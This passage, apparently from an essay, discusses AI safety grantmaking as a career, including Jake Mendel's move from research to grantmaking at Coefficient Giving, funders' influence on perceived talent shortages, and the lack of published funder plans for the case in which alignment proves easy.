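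Another reader divided an estimated 1,400 people in AI safety by 50 grantmakers and got 28 people each, which sounds manageable. A grantmaker answered that the estimate was too low and that the relevant number was how many people could work in the field with funding. That is fair, but nobody knows that number. Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, agreed that a lack of technical grantmakers had held the work back, but was surprised at how few excellent projects were ready for funding.

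It's also unclear how many of these jobs need a researcher. Muehlhauser says that generalist grantmaking often suits people straight out of university, and that several such hires moved large sums within 18 months. If so, the argument about technical literacy applies here too. Disappointed applicants complain that organizations plead for people and then reject nearly everyone. Employers could do both if they want judgment that an application form doesn't reveal.

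### Jake Mendel's move from research to grantmaking

A researcher is more likely to have an advantage on the technical safety team. Jake Mendel was a research scientist at Apollo Research, working mostly on unusual mathematical ideas, before he joined the team in November 2024. In *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, Mendel (2025) recalls that he was the only candidate left and that nobody else would have got the offer if he had refused. The team wanted people who could succeed in research, and most such people want to stay in research.

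So almost nothing Mendel did in the job would have happened without him. Some of his impact came from persuading people to attempt more. When the researcher Jason Gross asked for $10,000 worth of computing power, Mendel encouraged him to think bigger, and eventually gave him and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million. They founded Theorem, which works on proving mathematically that software does what it should. They say they would have been very unlikely to aim so high without the grant. Theorem then raised money at one of the highest valuations among startups in its accelerator group, which shows that investors liked it but not that it has made AI safer.

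Mendel reads papers and talks to leading researchers, while a generalist colleague often handles matters such as whether a grantee has a healthy board, and the team needs both. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a fellowship in grantmaking, lists four mentors, of whom two had been researchers, one had been a consultant and one had managed operations.

A colleague thinks Mendel had far more impact on theory and interpretability than he would have had by doing the research himself, because he funded dozens of projects and could judge them faster. That seems likely, though the colleague was recruiting for the team. A critic of the funder thought most of its grantmakers lacked a good grasp of the hardest parts of alignment, and suggested about ten people to it. Many of them didn't want to leave research but would have made grants part-time.

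But the move tells us little about what to do if alignment is easy, because Mendel moved to a job funding alignment research. Suppose a year of grantmaking produces *K* units of alignment research that wouldn't otherwise happen. That is worth *Kv*, while a year of his own research is worth 10*v*, so he should move when

*Kv* > 10*v*, which means *K* > 10.

The value of research, *v*, cancels out. If it falls, both jobs lose value together, and so do programs that recruit people into alignment. A researcher who has concluded that alignment needs no more work gains nothing by funding or training others to do it, and would have to make grants in another field. Coefficient Giving now lists Jake Mendel under special projects for short timelines, which may take him further from alignment.

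Some people have left grantmaking. Ajeya Cotra, who investigated the Hugging Face attack for METR, was one of three long-serving strategy staff who left Coefficient Giving in 2025. The CEO's letter also says that some recruits think safety work at AI companies is about as valuable as grantmaking, and that they can earn millions there.

### What funders know and what they influence

Funders have better information than almost anyone else who gives career advice. They see failed projects, confidential references and private plans, and they can compare many organizations. If a grantmaker privately tells a researcher that a particular evaluation group can't find anyone to lead its experiments, that is more useful than a published survey.

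A large funder helps create the demand it observes. When Coefficient Giving triples its technical safety budget, its grantees advertise more research jobs, and training programs prepare people for them. A reviewer who counts those job postings will conclude that the field needs researchers. If Coefficient Giving had funded lobbying instead, the same reviewer would probably have concluded that the field needs lobbyists.

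The sources are also less independent than they look. Coefficient Giving funds 80,000 Hours, and it also funds MATS, BlueDot and Constellation, which all train people choosing a career. 80,000 Hours discloses that a former Coefficient Giving employee wrote its review of grantmaking. When these organizations agree about a shortage, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it separately, even if everyone is honest. The same review warns that applicants flatter funders and treat their passing remarks as conditions, so funders may hear their own opinions repeated back.

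Green-Lowe blames the shortage of advocates on the makeup of the grantmaking teams. He counts about four people with an academic style for each political advocate, and thinks they favor work they understand. He isn't neutral, since Coefficient Giving had refused to fund his lobbying group. A governance grantmaker whom Zurek interviewed replied that experience in advocacy teaches less than people suppose, because advocates seldom find out which of their actions worked. If so, funders can't easily tell whether they have neglected advocacy either.

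### No stated plan for easy alignment

None of these funders appears to have published a policy for the case in which alignment proves easy. The closest is the CEO's letter, which describes a diversified approach of backing work that seems useful in many different futures, without relying on a single theory of how to make AI go well. Coefficient Giving has a team preparing for the possibility that powerful AI arrives soon, but it hasn't said what evidence about how hard alignment is would make it cut its alignment budget, or where the money would go.

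Its AI governance call covered misuse by people as well as loss of control over AI systems, and its biosecurity program doesn't depend on alignment being hard, so funding for both could presumably continue after good news about alignment. Some of the projects Muehlhauser wants to start would still matter too, such as technology for verifying international agreements, but better monitoring of models' reasoning would probably become less urgent.

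A researcher who leaves because alignment looks easy therefore can't cite a funder's policy to justify the move. In applying for a transition grant, the researcher will have to explain which other danger the new work would reduce and why someone trained in alignment should do it.
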